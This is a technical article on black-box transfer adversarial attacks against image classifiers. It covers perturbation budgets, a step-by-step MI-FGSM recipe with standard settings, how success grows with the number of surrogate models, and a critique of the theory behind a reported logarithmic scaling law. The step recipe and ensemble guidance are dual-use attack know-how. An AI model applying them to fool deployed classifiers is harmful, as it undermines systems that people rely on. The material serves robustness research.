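# How the success of black-box transfer attacks grows with the number of surrogate models

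## Transfer attacks and the number of surrogate models

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. People often can't see the change. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Images that fool one classifier frequently fool others, even those with a different architecture. This transferability matters for security because it lets someone attack a classifier without access to its internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on surrogate models, which are networks whose weights anyone can download, and submits it unchanged to the hidden network, called the target model. An ensemble attack is a transfer attack that uses several surrogates at once, which raises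 the question of how much each extra surrogate helps.

### What the attacker may change and see

Studies define "slightly" by setting a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight levels. In symbols, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original image and x is the altered one. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports that success against a hidden model grew about linearly as the budget rose from 1 to 40 levels. Success rates measured at 8/255 and 16/255, both of which are used in the literature, are therefore not directly comparable.

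Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, from two kinds of black-box attacker, one who can probe the model with inputs and observe the outputs and one who cannot. An attacker who can probe the target can search for a working image using its output scores, or only its final label, or can train a copy of the target on its outputs. These methods all take queries, often very many, and a service can count them. A transfer attack needs no queries, but the attacker gets no feedback while building the image, so the surrogates are nearly all the evidence about how the target will behave.

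An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one label chosen in advance, such as "ship" for a photograph of a cat. Targeted attacks are much harder. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images for which the attack succeeds. Researchers usually start from images that every model in the study classifies correctly, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successful attacks.

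### The ensemble objective

Suppose the attacker holds T surrogates, f₁ to f_T, and wants the label y. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as:

minimise over x: (1/T) · [L(f₁(x), y) + … + L(f_T(x), y)], subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

L is a loss function, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A low average loss means that the surrogates generally assign a high probability to "ship". In an untargeted attack, y is the true label and the attacker maximises the average loss instead.

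The attacker wants to minimise the expected loss over all the classifiers that the target might be. Nobody can compute that, so the attacker estimates it with the average loss over T surrogates. Model training similarly adjusts weights to lower the average loss on a sample of examples, in the hope that the loss will also be low on examples outside the sample. In an ensemble attack, the pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training examples, and the hidden target to the test example. Dong and colleagues drew this comparison in 2017, describing the attacker as someone who "trains" an adversarial example on a set of models.

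Comparing surrogate models to training examples predicts overfitting, which does occur. An image can depend on a quirk of one surrogate that no other network shares. The comparison also suggests that more surrogates should help, as more data does. This led Liu and colleagues to try ensembles of up to 64 models and fit a logarithmic curve to the results. The comparison's weak point is that statistical learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples come independently from one population, whereas public ImageNet classifiers share their training data and often much of their design.

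### One step of the baseline attack

Most later experiments use or build on the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Dong and colleagues introduced. It changes the image in a fixed number of small steps and keeps a running record, g, of the directions that raised the loss. One step of the untargeted version goes as follows.

1. Run the current image x through the surrogates, combine their outputs into one loss J, and compute the gradient ∇J, which gives for every pixel value the direction and rate at which J rises.
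2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that steps with large gradients do not drown out the rest, and add it to the record: g ← μ·g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction of the sign of g: x ← x + α·sign(g).
4. Clip the result so that it stays within the budget and remains a valid image.

The standard settings are ten steps, μ = 1 and α equal to ε divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 16 levels each pixel value moves 1.6 levels per step. A targeted attack subtracts in the third line, because it wants the loss for the chosen label to fall. (Dong and colleagues write T for the number of steps, which is easy to confuse with ensemble size.)

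The momentum term μ·g is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v4 using a related network, Inception v3, as the only surrogate. One large step fooled Inception v4 with 28.2% of images. Ten small steps fooled it with 22.8% of images without momentum and 48.8% with momentum. Both ten-step versions fooled the surrogate with every image.

### From one surrogate to a handful

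The idea of attacking several models together to fool another goes back to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2024 paper. They used five ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16). Each was the hidden target in turn, with the other four as surrogates. They tested the attacks on 100 images that all five classified correctly, and for targeted attacks they hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true one.

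Targeted attacks from a single surrogate made another model assign the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the images. With four surrogates, the rates were 46% on ResNet-50, 43% on ResNet-101, 38% on ResNet-152, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 61% to 95% of the images with one surrogate, depending on the pair of surrogate and target models, and on 94% to 100% with four.

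The jump in targeted success is far too large to be noise, even though each rate, measured on 100 images, has a standard error of up to five points. Greater distortion may explain part of it. The 2016 experiments had no fixed ε and measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values, which averaged about 30 levels for the four-surrogate targeted images and 23 for the single-surrogate ones. Larger distortions did not improve the single-surrogate attacks, so distortion cannot be the whole explanation. But these images are well beyond what later experiments allow, since a limit of 16/255 caps the root mean square at 16 levels. In the untargeted attacks, the ensemble did better despite a smaller distortion (about 17 levels against 23). The ResNets were also the easiest victims for targeted attacks, and whenever one ResNet was hidden, the other two were among the surrogates.

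Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric reason why the images transfer. The five networks' loss gradients on the same image were almost at right angles to one another, so the direction that most increases one network's loss is a poor guide to the direction that most increases another's. But in a two-dimensional slice through image space, the boundaries of the regions where each network gives the correct label lined up well. This is at least consistent with surrogates contributing different information about a shared weakness.

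Their formula averaged the probabilities that the surrogates assign to the chosen label and then took the logarithm, whereas the average loss given above takes the logarithms first. Later papers sometimes credit them with averaging losses. If one surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 0.97 and three others give it 0.01, the average probability is 0.25 and the resulting loss is 1.4, while the average of the four separate losses is about 3.5. Averaging probabilities can therefore produce a much lower loss even when three of the four surrogates are not fooled, and in 2016 some of the targeted images did fail on models inside the ensemble.

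Dong and colleagues compared both rules with a third, averaging the logits, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They used three surrogates to attack a held-out fourth model, and averaging the logits worked best every time, by 3 to 9 percentage points in the MI-FGSM runs. So the combining rule can noticeably change the success rate even when the number of surrogates stays the same.

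The same experiments compare one surrogate with three fairly cleanly, since the images, the budget of 16/255 and the number of steps stayed the same. The best single surrogate had a success rate of 69.8% against Inception v3, and the three together had 87.9%. Across the four held-out targets, the ensemble beat the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 percentage points. Attacks succeeded less often against networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Ensembles of six surrogates, two of them also trained this way, fooled three such networks at rates of 23.3% to 40.3%.

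### The 2017 competition and the habit of small ensembles

Google Brain organised a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference that tested these methods under a time limit. Teams submitted attack and defence programs, each of which had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. The organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 unpublished images, with maximum perturbations from 4/255 to 16/255. The attackers could not query the defences.

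Dong's team won both attack tracks. Its untargeted entry used MI-FGSM on eight surrogates and fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, used seven. Four of the top five untargeted entries took between 421 and 497 seconds for a typical batch, close to the time limit. The other took 76 seconds because it produced perturbations with a network trained in advance on eight classifiers.

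Targeted attacks did worse, with a winning score of 40%. Dong's team reported no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it aimed at two or five popular public networks, depending on the budget, apparently expecting defenders to have built on them. If so, part of the 40% came from correctly guessing which networks the defenders used. The contrast with the 11% to 46% of 2016 is consistent with the much tighter budgets.

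Seven or eight surrogates was the high end, and later papers mostly used fewer. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the typical number below five and attribute this to limits on time and memory. Each surrogate adds a forward and a backward pass to every step, and its weights and intermediate results take up GPU memory. In their measurements on 1,000 images, going from three surrogates to four in a mixed ensemble raised the running time from 3.5 to 4.5 minutes and peak memory from 16.0 to 17.9 gigabytes.

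Those numbers are manageable, but the computation becomes a serious burden when researchers combine ensembles with other techniques, as they usually do. For instance, variance tuning steadies each gradient by averaging over about 20 nearby copies of the image, so four surrogates and ten steps require over 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for plain MI-FGSM. Anyone who wants adversarial examples in bulk, to train a more robust classifier, must repeat this computation for every image. Convention probably also kept ensembles small. Four surrogates became a standard setting, and results from a new method that used ten would not have been comparable with the published ones.

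Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and still tested the ensemble methods on four surrogates. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fooled the vision transformer ViT, which has a quite different design, 14.5% of the time. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates raised that rate to 32.2%. The same change raised the rate from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, another transformer, but only from 40.6% to 43.4% on an adversarially trained model.

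Researchers have also tried better ways of combining a roughly fixed number of surrogates, with disputed results. Yang and colleagues found that two such rules, SVRE and SMER, beat plain averaging over four surrogates by 7 to 8 points, but in tests by Wang and colleagues both rules did slightly worse than plain averaging. Improvements to the single-surrogate attack have helped more clearly. The strongest method in the 2026 benchmark, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time using ResNet-50 alone. Because success also depends on these other choices, the effect of the number of surrogates is best judged with the rest of the attack held constant.

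### Three counts that share a name

Papers use "the number of models" for at least three quantities. Ensemble size, T, is the number of surrogates in an attack that uses all of them at every step. Pool size, s, is the number available to an attack that draws only some of them at each step. Models per step, m, is the number whose gradients the attacker computes in one step, and it largely determines how much computation the attack needs. All three are equal in the ordinary ensemble attack, so early papers did not need to distinguish them. They differ when an attack samples from a pool, as Yang and colleagues' attack does.

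Take an attacker who has downloaded 20 classifiers and runs ten steps per image.

| What the attacker does | Models available | Models per step (m) | Ensemble size (T) | Different models used | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 20 at every step | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Picks four and keeps them | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Draws a random four at each step | 20 | 4 | none fixed | about 18 on average | 40 |

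The last attack has a pool of 20 models but uses only four at each step, so it takes about as much computation as a four-model attack. On average, about 18 of the models influence the image, because a given classifier misses any one step with probability 0.8 and all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Plotting the attack's success at "4 models" would make small ensembles look stronger than they are, while plotting it at "20" would understate what a full ensemble of 20 can do.

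Even in 2017, some entries did not attack the same number of models at every step. Huang found little benefit in keeping undefended networks in the ensemble once the attack had fooled them, so he chose by trial and error which of the seven classifiers to include at each step. Kurakin and colleagues describe a third-placed targeted entry that could drop a model from a step when its loss was already small enough.

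## What theory predicts as surrogates are added

The ensemble objective is an average over a sample of T surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues use mostly standard statistical arguments about how such averages converge as the sample grows. They conclude that the distance between the crafted image and the ideal one shrinks as 1/√T, and that the gap between its loss and the best possible value shrinks as 1/T. Real attacks don't meet the conditions behind this result, though some of these violations weaken it much more than others.

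### Where the 1/√T and 1/T rates come from

R(x) is the expected loss of an image x over the population of classifiers, and R̂(x) is its average loss over the T surrogates. The ideal image x* minimises R, and the crafted image x̂ minimises R̂. The excess loss, R(x̂) − R(x*), is the extra expected loss that results from using T surrogates instead of the whole population.

Both rates appear in a toy case with a single pixel. Suppose surrogate i has loss ½(x − aᵢ)², where the minimum aᵢ varies across models with mean a and variance σ². The ideal pixel value is a. The crafted value is the mean of the T minima, which differs from a by about σ/√T if the aᵢ are independent. The excess loss is half the square of that difference, so it averages σ²/(2T).

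The general proof follows the same path with 150,000 or so pixel values in place of one.

1. At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient is zero, so ∇R(x*) = 0 and ∇R̂(x̂) = 0.
2. Close to x*, the gradient of the average loss changes almost linearly: 0 ≈ ∇R̂(x*) + Ĥ(x̂ − x*). Here Ĥ is the Hessian of R̂, the matrix of its second derivatives. Rearranging gives x̂ − x* ≈ −Ĥ⁻¹∇R̂(x*).
3. ∇R̂(x*) is the average of T independent gradients whose expected value is zero. By the central limit theorem it is roughly normal with covariance Σ/T, where Σ is the covariance of one surrogate's gradient. Meanwhile Ĥ approaches H, the Hessian of R. So √T(x̂ − x*) tends to a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹.
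4. Around x*, the linear term in R vanishes because ∇R(x*) = 0. What remains is R(x̂) − R(x*) ≈ ½(x̂ − x*)ᵀH(x̂ − x*), the square of a distance that shrinks as 1/√T. The excess loss therefore shrinks as 1/T, with an average of trace(H⁻¹Σ)/(2T).

(The paper's main text has the wrong sign on an exponent in the last limit. The appendix has the right one, and the rates are the same either way.)

Going from 16 surrogates to 64 should therefore halve the distance to the ideal image and cut the excess loss to a quarter. The trace, which sets the scale, is large when the gradient varies widely between surrogates, or when the loss curves so gently that small errors in the gradient move the minimum a long way.

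The theorem assumes that x̂ approaches x* as T grows. But a neural network's loss has many local minima over the pixels, and an attack that takes a few dozen steps may stop at a minimum other than x*, or before reaching any minimum.

### What the perturbation budget changes

Step 1 is wrong for the problem that attackers solve. They minimise the loss subject to a limit on every pixel value. The best permitted image usually has many pixels at that limit, and the loss would keep falling if those pixels could move further. In the toy case with a = 3 and x restricted to between −1 and 1, the best permitted value is x = 1, where the slope is −2.

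The error carries over into step 4. If the gradient of R at x* isn't zero, the expansion keeps a linear term that appears to shrink only as 1/√T, so the 1/T rate for the loss would no longer hold.

The result probably still holds under a pixel budget, though the proof doesn't show why. *Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi and Ruan, 2016) gives the limiting distribution of the solution for constrained problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) expected loss. The solution still converges at a rate of 1/√T, but it deviates only in directions that the active constraints leave free. For a pixel budget, this means ignoring the pixels at their limits and applying the formula to the others. If the expected gradient pushes a pixel firmly against its limit, the average gradient of a large enough sample pushes it the same way. The crafted and ideal images then agree exactly on that pixel,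 so it adds nothing to the linear term. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, the excess loss multiplied by the sample size still has a limiting distribution when constraints apply.

Pixels at their limits can even speed up convergence. In the toy case with a = 3, suppose the low points follow a normal distribution with σ = 1. The mean of four low points falls below 1 about three times in 100,000, so four surrogates almost always give exactly the ideal pixel value. An attack that drives nearly every pixel to its limit might therefore converge faster than 1/T.

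So the budget invalidates the proof and changes the constant, but it does not necessarily change the rate. The corrected proof assumes that the expected loss is convex, or at least that it has a well-behaved minimum and the attack finds it. Duchi and Ruan also require the attacker to solve the surrogate problem accurately enough that the gap between the loss reached and the minimum shrinks faster than 1/T.

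### The cross-entropy version

Liu and colleagues also state that, with cross-entropy loss, the gradient covariance Σ equals the Hessian H. The matrix H⁻¹Σ is then the identity, its trace is the number of pixel values D, and the average excess loss is D/(2T). Unlike the general result, this formula has no unknown constant, so anyone can check it against measured losses.

The equality comes from statistics, where it links two ways of writing the Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about a model's parameters. *FIT* (2022) sets out the proof line by line. For a loss of −log p, the second derivative has two parts:

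∇²(−log p) = ∇p∇pᵀ/p² − ∇²p/p

The first part is the gradient of the loss multiplied by itself, and its average is the covariance. The second part averages to zero if the outcomes come from the distribution p, because weighting each outcome by p cancels the p in the denominator and leaves the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) warns that the equality fails when the outcomes come from any other distribution.

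An attacker, by contrast, differentiates with respect to pixels, keeps the label fixed at "ship", and averages over classifiers. The probabilities that 64 classifiers assign to "ship" don't add up to any fixed number, so the second part need not be zero.

One pixel and two equally common classifiers are enough to show that Σ and H can differ. A brighter pixel (larger x) makes the first classifier more confident that the image is a ship and the second less confident. Their probabilities for "ship" are s(b + x) and s(b − x), where s is the logistic function. The best compromise is x = 0. If both classifiers assign "ship" a probability of 0.9 there, the slopes of their losses are −0.1 and +0.1, so Σ = 0.01, while H = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Assuming that Σ equals H then overstates the excess loss ninefold. If both probabilities are 0.2, Σ = 0.64 and H = 0.16, and the assumption understates the excess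 loss fourfold. Σ and H are equal only when both probabilities are 0.5.

The prediction is worse for real images. The experiments used colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. With T = 64 surrogates, the predicted excess loss D/(2T) is 150,528/128 = 1,176. The measured losses are roughly between 0 and 10, and a classifier that assigns equal probability to 1,000 labels has a loss of only 6.9. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the excess can't be larger than the loss itself. The attacker would need more than 7,500 surrogates to bring D/(2T) below 10.

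Part of the problem is that 64 surrogates are far too few to count as "large T" in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear up to their final layer. With 1,000 labels, the loss of such a network can curve in at most 999 independent directions at a given image. Sixty-four such networks supply at most 63,936 directions, fewer than half the number of pixel values, so Ĥ has no inverse and step 2 fails. The general formula, trace(H⁻¹Σ)/(2T), may still be reasonable if the trace includes only the directions that matter to the attack. An excess loss of 1 at T = 64 would correspond to a trace of 128, but Liu and colleagues don't estimate the trace.

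They also acknowledge that their public ImageNet models do not strictly satisfy the assumption of independent draws, and they present the theorems as a sign of convergence with no direct connection to the measured results. That is a fair description of the general theorem, but the cross-entropy version is better disregarded.

### Why a 1/T loss does not give a logarithmic success rate

If the 1/T rate for the loss were exactly right, each doubling of the ensemble would halve the remaining excess and so help half as much as the one before. Under the log-linear law that Liu and colleagues fit to their measurements, every doubling adds the same number of percentage points. The table compares the two patterns using invented success rates that start at 20% and end at about 80%.

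| Ensemble size (T) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from 80% shrinks as 1/T | 20% | 50% | 65% | 73% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| Log-linear | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The first attacker has little reason to use more than eight surrogates, while the second attacker gains as much from adding the last 32 surrogates as from adding the second. The logarithmic curve can't continue forever either, since at this slope the success rate would exceed 100% beyond 256 surrogates.

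The first row assumes that the success rate responds smoothly to the excess loss. But for a single image, the target either gives the chosen label or doesn't. Each image can be modeled as having a threshold, the number of surrogates at which the attack begins to work on the target. The success rate with T surrogates is then the share of images with thresholds of T or less. If each doubling of T takes in the same number of new images, with as many thresholds between 2 and 4 as between 32 and 64, the success rate rises linearly with log T, even though each image's excess loss falls as 1/T.

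A logarithmic success curve is therefore compatible with the theorem, but its shape would come from how difficulty varies across images, which the theorem does not describe. Liu and colleagues' description of their results is also confusing, because they write that the loss falls exponentially with T, which is much faster than 1/T, yet they fit it with a straight line against log T.

### Surrogates that resemble one another

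Correlation between surrogates has a more lasting effect than the budget. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* that classifiers trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy examples right and the same hard ones wrong, so it isn't safe to treat them as independent.

Take T quantities, such as one component of each surrogate's gradient, that all have variance σ², with the same correlation ρ between every pair. Their sum has variance Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ². Dividing by T² gives the variance of the average:

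ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. An average of independent quantities would be equally noisy if it contained

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

of them, which is the effective number of surrogates. However large T becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | T = 4 | T = 16 | T = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | none |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |
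| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

With ρ = 0.1, 64 surrogates are equivalent to about 8.8 independent ones, and another million would add only 1.2 more. These correlations are illustrative, not measured. In the 2016 experiment with five ImageNet networks, the gradients were almost at right angles, so ρ may be small. But those gradients were taken at ordinary images, and the theory depends on the correlation at x*, where the attack has already made all the progress it can by following the average gradient.

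Features that the surrogates share can also help the attacker. If every surrogate relies on the same texture because all of them learned it from ImageNet, and the target learned it too, the attacker can exploit that shared reliance. The floor ρσ² is an error only to the extent that the surrogates share something the target lacks. A useful ρ would therefore depend on the target as well as the ensemble.

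### A bound that allows for dependence

The results so far apply as T approaches infinity. Yao and colleagues instead prove an upper bound on the transferability error that holds for any number of surrogates, including dependent ones. They study untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants a high loss, and define this error as the expected loss of the best permitted image minus that of the crafted image.

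The first step is to show that this error is at most twice the largest gap, over all images, between the expected loss and the surrogates' average loss. The crafted image does at least as well as the ideal one on the surrogates, because the attacker chose it to do best on them. The ideal image can do better in the population only if the surrogates' average loss differs from the expected loss on at least one of the two images. This argument uses no gradients or Hessians, so the budget causes no difficulty.

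The bound itself, with T for the number of surrogates as before, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ 4C + √[ (18γβ²/T) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · h^(1/α) / δ) ]

β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). C is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some choice of image can make the surrogates' losses follow a random pattern of plus and minus signs. For simple fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that C also falls as 1/√T, multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the weights. The remaining quantity, h, is a Hellinger integral that compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with what it would be if they were independent. It equals 1 under independence and grows with dependence.

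This upper bound gives 1/√T for the loss, whereas Liu and colleagues have 1/T. The two results are compatible because an upper bound may be loose, and this one covers loss surfaces far rougher than a smooth, bowl-shaped one.

The bound is very loose at realistic ensemble sizes. For independent surrogates with α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 1.63β at T = 64. The error can't exceed β, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 170 surrogates, even if C is zero.

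The bound is much looser when the surrogates are dependent. Yao and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which f(T) of the surrogates are fixed and the others vary freely over t possible parameter settings. The quantity under the square root becomes 18β² · ln t · f(T)/T, plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. The bound still tends to zero if f(T) grows more slowly than T, as ln T does, but it levels off above zero if a constant share of the surrogates is fixed. The bound is also of little use for networks of ordinary size. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so at 32 bits each, ln t is over 500 million. With just one fixed surrogate, the attacker would need around ten billion others before the bound dropped below β. Yao and colleagues note that the true dependence term may be smaller than their estimate.

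Their experiments agree with the direction the theory predicts. They trained 54 small networks on each of three simple image datasets and attacked a separately trained ResNet-18 with up to 18 of them at once. Success rose with the number of surrogates. But they added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones afterwards. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so the later surrogates were also more similar to the target, and the rise can't be attributed to the number of surrogates alone.

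The same paper also shows that, with squared-error loss, the expected loss of an image equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of predictions across the population of models. For a given average prediction, an image has a higher expected loss if the models disagree more about it. In the experiments, most of the loss came from the average prediction. The variance was roughly a tenth of the loss in one set of runs and about a hundredth in some of the CIFAR-10 runs.

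### Drawing from the wrong population

All these results assume that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues suggest defining that population broadly, as all classifiers with low error, so that it includes both a convolutional surrogate and a transformer target. This satisfies the assumption in theory, but an attacker downloads models that other people have chosen to publish, which are hardly a random sample of that population.

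Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give up the assumption. Their example is an attacker who uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and faces ViT as the target. Both networks learned from the same dataset, but they differ in architecture and training strategy. The analysis starts from an identity:

R_target(x) = R_surrogate(x) + [R_target(x) − R_surrogate(x)]

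R_surrogate is the expected loss over the population that supplies the surrogates, and R_target is the expected loss over the population that supplies the target. The attacker wants a low loss here, for targeted and untargeted attacks alike, because Zheng and colleagues reverse the sign in the untargeted case. Bounding the two parts separately leads to:

R_target(x̂) ≤ A + Δ/c₁ + c₂r + E(T)

A is the highest average loss on the actual surrogates for any image within a small distance of x̂. It is low when the crafted image lies in a broad, flat region of low loss, where a slight shift between models raises the loss little. Δ measures how differently the two populations respond to adversarial images, r is an upper bound on the crafted image's expected loss over the surrogate population, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that set the trade-off between terms. E(T) accounts for the error from having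 only T surrogates and falls roughly as √(D/T).

In the simplest version of the bound, the c₂r term drops out. Δ is then the largest difference in average loss between the two populations over images that already work well on the surrogate population, so differences on ordinary photographs do not count. Nobody can calculate Δ without access to the target population, and bounding a gap by the largest gap of its kind is close to a tautology. The value of E(T) is not useful either. When the neighbourhood radius equals the pixel budget, E(T) is about 20 for 64 surrogates and 224 × 224 images, even though losses run only from 0 to 1. Getting it below 1 would take about 26,000 surrogates. A wider neighbourhood makes E(T) smaller, but then A must cover shifts as large as the attack's own perturbation.

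The bound is more useful for sorting attack techniques by what they can achieve. Zheng and colleagues group momentum with better rules for combining gradients, because both lower the loss on the surrogates the attacker already has. Randomly resizing or shifting the image belongs in a different group because it imitates classifiers the attacker doesn't have, and so targets Δ. Adding more surrogates from the same source reduces E(T) but doesn't change Δ, which doesn't depend on T.

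The toy case shows why. Let the surrogates' low points have mean a_S and the targets' low points have mean a_T. As T grows, the crafted pixel value homes in on a_S, which is the right answer for the surrogate population and the wrong one for the target. The expected excess loss on the targets is

½(a_S − a_T)² + σ²/(2T)

Suppose the two means are half a standard deviation apart. The first term is then 0.125σ² whatever the attacker does. The second is also 0.125σ² at T = 4, but only 0.008σ² at T = 64. Going from 4 surrogates to 64 therefore cuts the total from 0.25σ² to 0.133σ², and no number of surrogates can bring it below 0.125σ². Similarly, calling more people in a landline-only poll reduces the sampling error but not the bias from excluding people without landlines.

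This floor and the floor for correlated surrogates can describe the same error. Surrogates with a positive correlation ρ behave as if each one's low point were the sum of a shared component and an individual one. Once the shared component is fixed, the low points are independent draws from a population whose centre is shifted by that component. Adding a correlation penalty to a population gap for the same collection may therefore count the same error twice.

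The floor changes if the new surrogates come from a different population of models. An attacker who adds 32 transformers to 32 convolutional networks doubles the number of surrogates T, but also shifts a_S, probably towards any target that is a transformer. A curve of success against ensemble size isolates the effect of size only if the mix of models stays the same throughout, for instance because the experimenter draws every ensemble at random from one list.

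## The 64-model experiment and its logarithmic fit

Liu and colleagues kept the mix of models roughly steady by drawing ensembles of different sizes at random from a list of 64 public classifiers. Success against hidden classifiers kept rising as the ensembles grew towards the full 64, and a straight line against the logarithm of the ensemble size T describes the rise fairly well. The rise is convincing, but its exact shape is much less certain because each curve has only seven points and several other formulas would fit them about as well.

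### The set-up

The surrogates came from Torchvision and Timm, two public libraries of pretrained vision models. They ranged from AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012, to vision transformers. The ensembles had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 members, and the attack used every member at every step, so T is both the ensemble size and the number of models used per step. The seven hidden targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, families that Liu and colleagues left out of the surrogates.

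All the main attacks were targeted. Liu and colleagues took 100 images from the 2017 NIPS competition dataset, resized them to 224 × 224 pixels, and tried to make the target models label them as a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and each attack ran for 40 steps.

The experiment used SSA-CWA, an attack that combines two earlier methods. The common weakness method (CWA) looks for an image close to a low point of every surrogate's loss, in a region where those losses are fairly flat. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) computes gradients on copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies, which imitates having more models. Adding SSA to CWA in place of plain momentum raised the success rate against Swin-v2 from 44% to 65% for "car" and from 36% to 62% for "ship". The gains for "car" and "ship" were 6 and 9 points on ConvNeXt, and 10 and 11 points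 on ResNeXt-50.

Liu and colleagues posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in May and June 2025. An earlier version lists all 64 surrogates by name. Many are closely related, with 26 coming from four convolutional families (eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets and five ResNets). Ten are transformers or hybrids of the two designs. About half of all random four-model ensembles from that list would contain none of these ten, compared with about 4% of 16-model ensembles. So a larger ensemble, even a randomly drawn one, gives a better average and is also more likely to include a model related to the target.

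### The law

The formula that Liu and colleagues fit is

ASR = α log T + C

Since log 1 = 0, C is the predicted success rate with a single surrogate. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the number of surrogates raises the predicted rate by α percentage points.

Suppose α is 8 points. Going from 1 surrogate to 64 takes six doublings and adds 48 points. The second surrogate adds 8 points, but the 65th adds only 8 × log₂(65/64), or about 0.18. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 also adds 8 points, an average of 0.25 per added surrogate. Computation grows in proportion to T. With 40 steps, an attack using one surrogate requires at least 40 gradient computations per image, and one using 64 requires at least 2,560. Each doubling therefore requires twice as much additional computation as the previous one for the same gain.

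The slope of 8 is only an illustration. Liu and colleagues report an overall improvement of over 30% against classifiers. If that figure is in percentage points and covers the whole range from 1 to 64 surrogates, the slope is a little over 5 points per doubling.

According to the paper, C depends on many things, including the attack's settings, the architecture and the chosen label. The paper also claims that once the label is fixed, α depends only on the target model, and that targets with the same architecture have the same α whatever their other settings.

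This claim can't be true in general. If an attack already succeeds 80% of the time with a single surrogate, six doublings can add at most 20 points, an average of 3.3 per doubling, so anything that raises C enough must lower α. In the paper's comparison of attack algorithms on the same targets, the trend also varied by algorithm. The claim makes more sense as a description of one attack at one budget, with success rates well below 100%.

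### How well the line fits

To judge the fit, Liu and colleagues report the mean squared error over all seven targets, which is the average squared gap between the measured values and the line. Its square root gives the size of a typical gap.

| Target label | Error in ASR | Typical miss (points) | Error in loss | Typical miss (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.0040 | 6.3 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.0040 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
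| Ship | 0.0038 | 6.2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Deer | 0.0025 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bird | 0.0023 | 4.8 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A miss of 5 or 6 points matters less the further the curve rises. With errors of this size, the line accounts for 86% to 92% of the variation if success climbs 48 points over the seven sizes, but only 71% to 81% if it climbs 30 points.

Even if the logarithmic law were exactly right, the choice of 100 images alone would give a curve rising from 20% to 70% a mean squared error of up to about 0.0016. The reported errors are roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times that. The excess could come from the random choice of surrogates or from real curvature, and the averaged errors aren't enough to distinguish the two.

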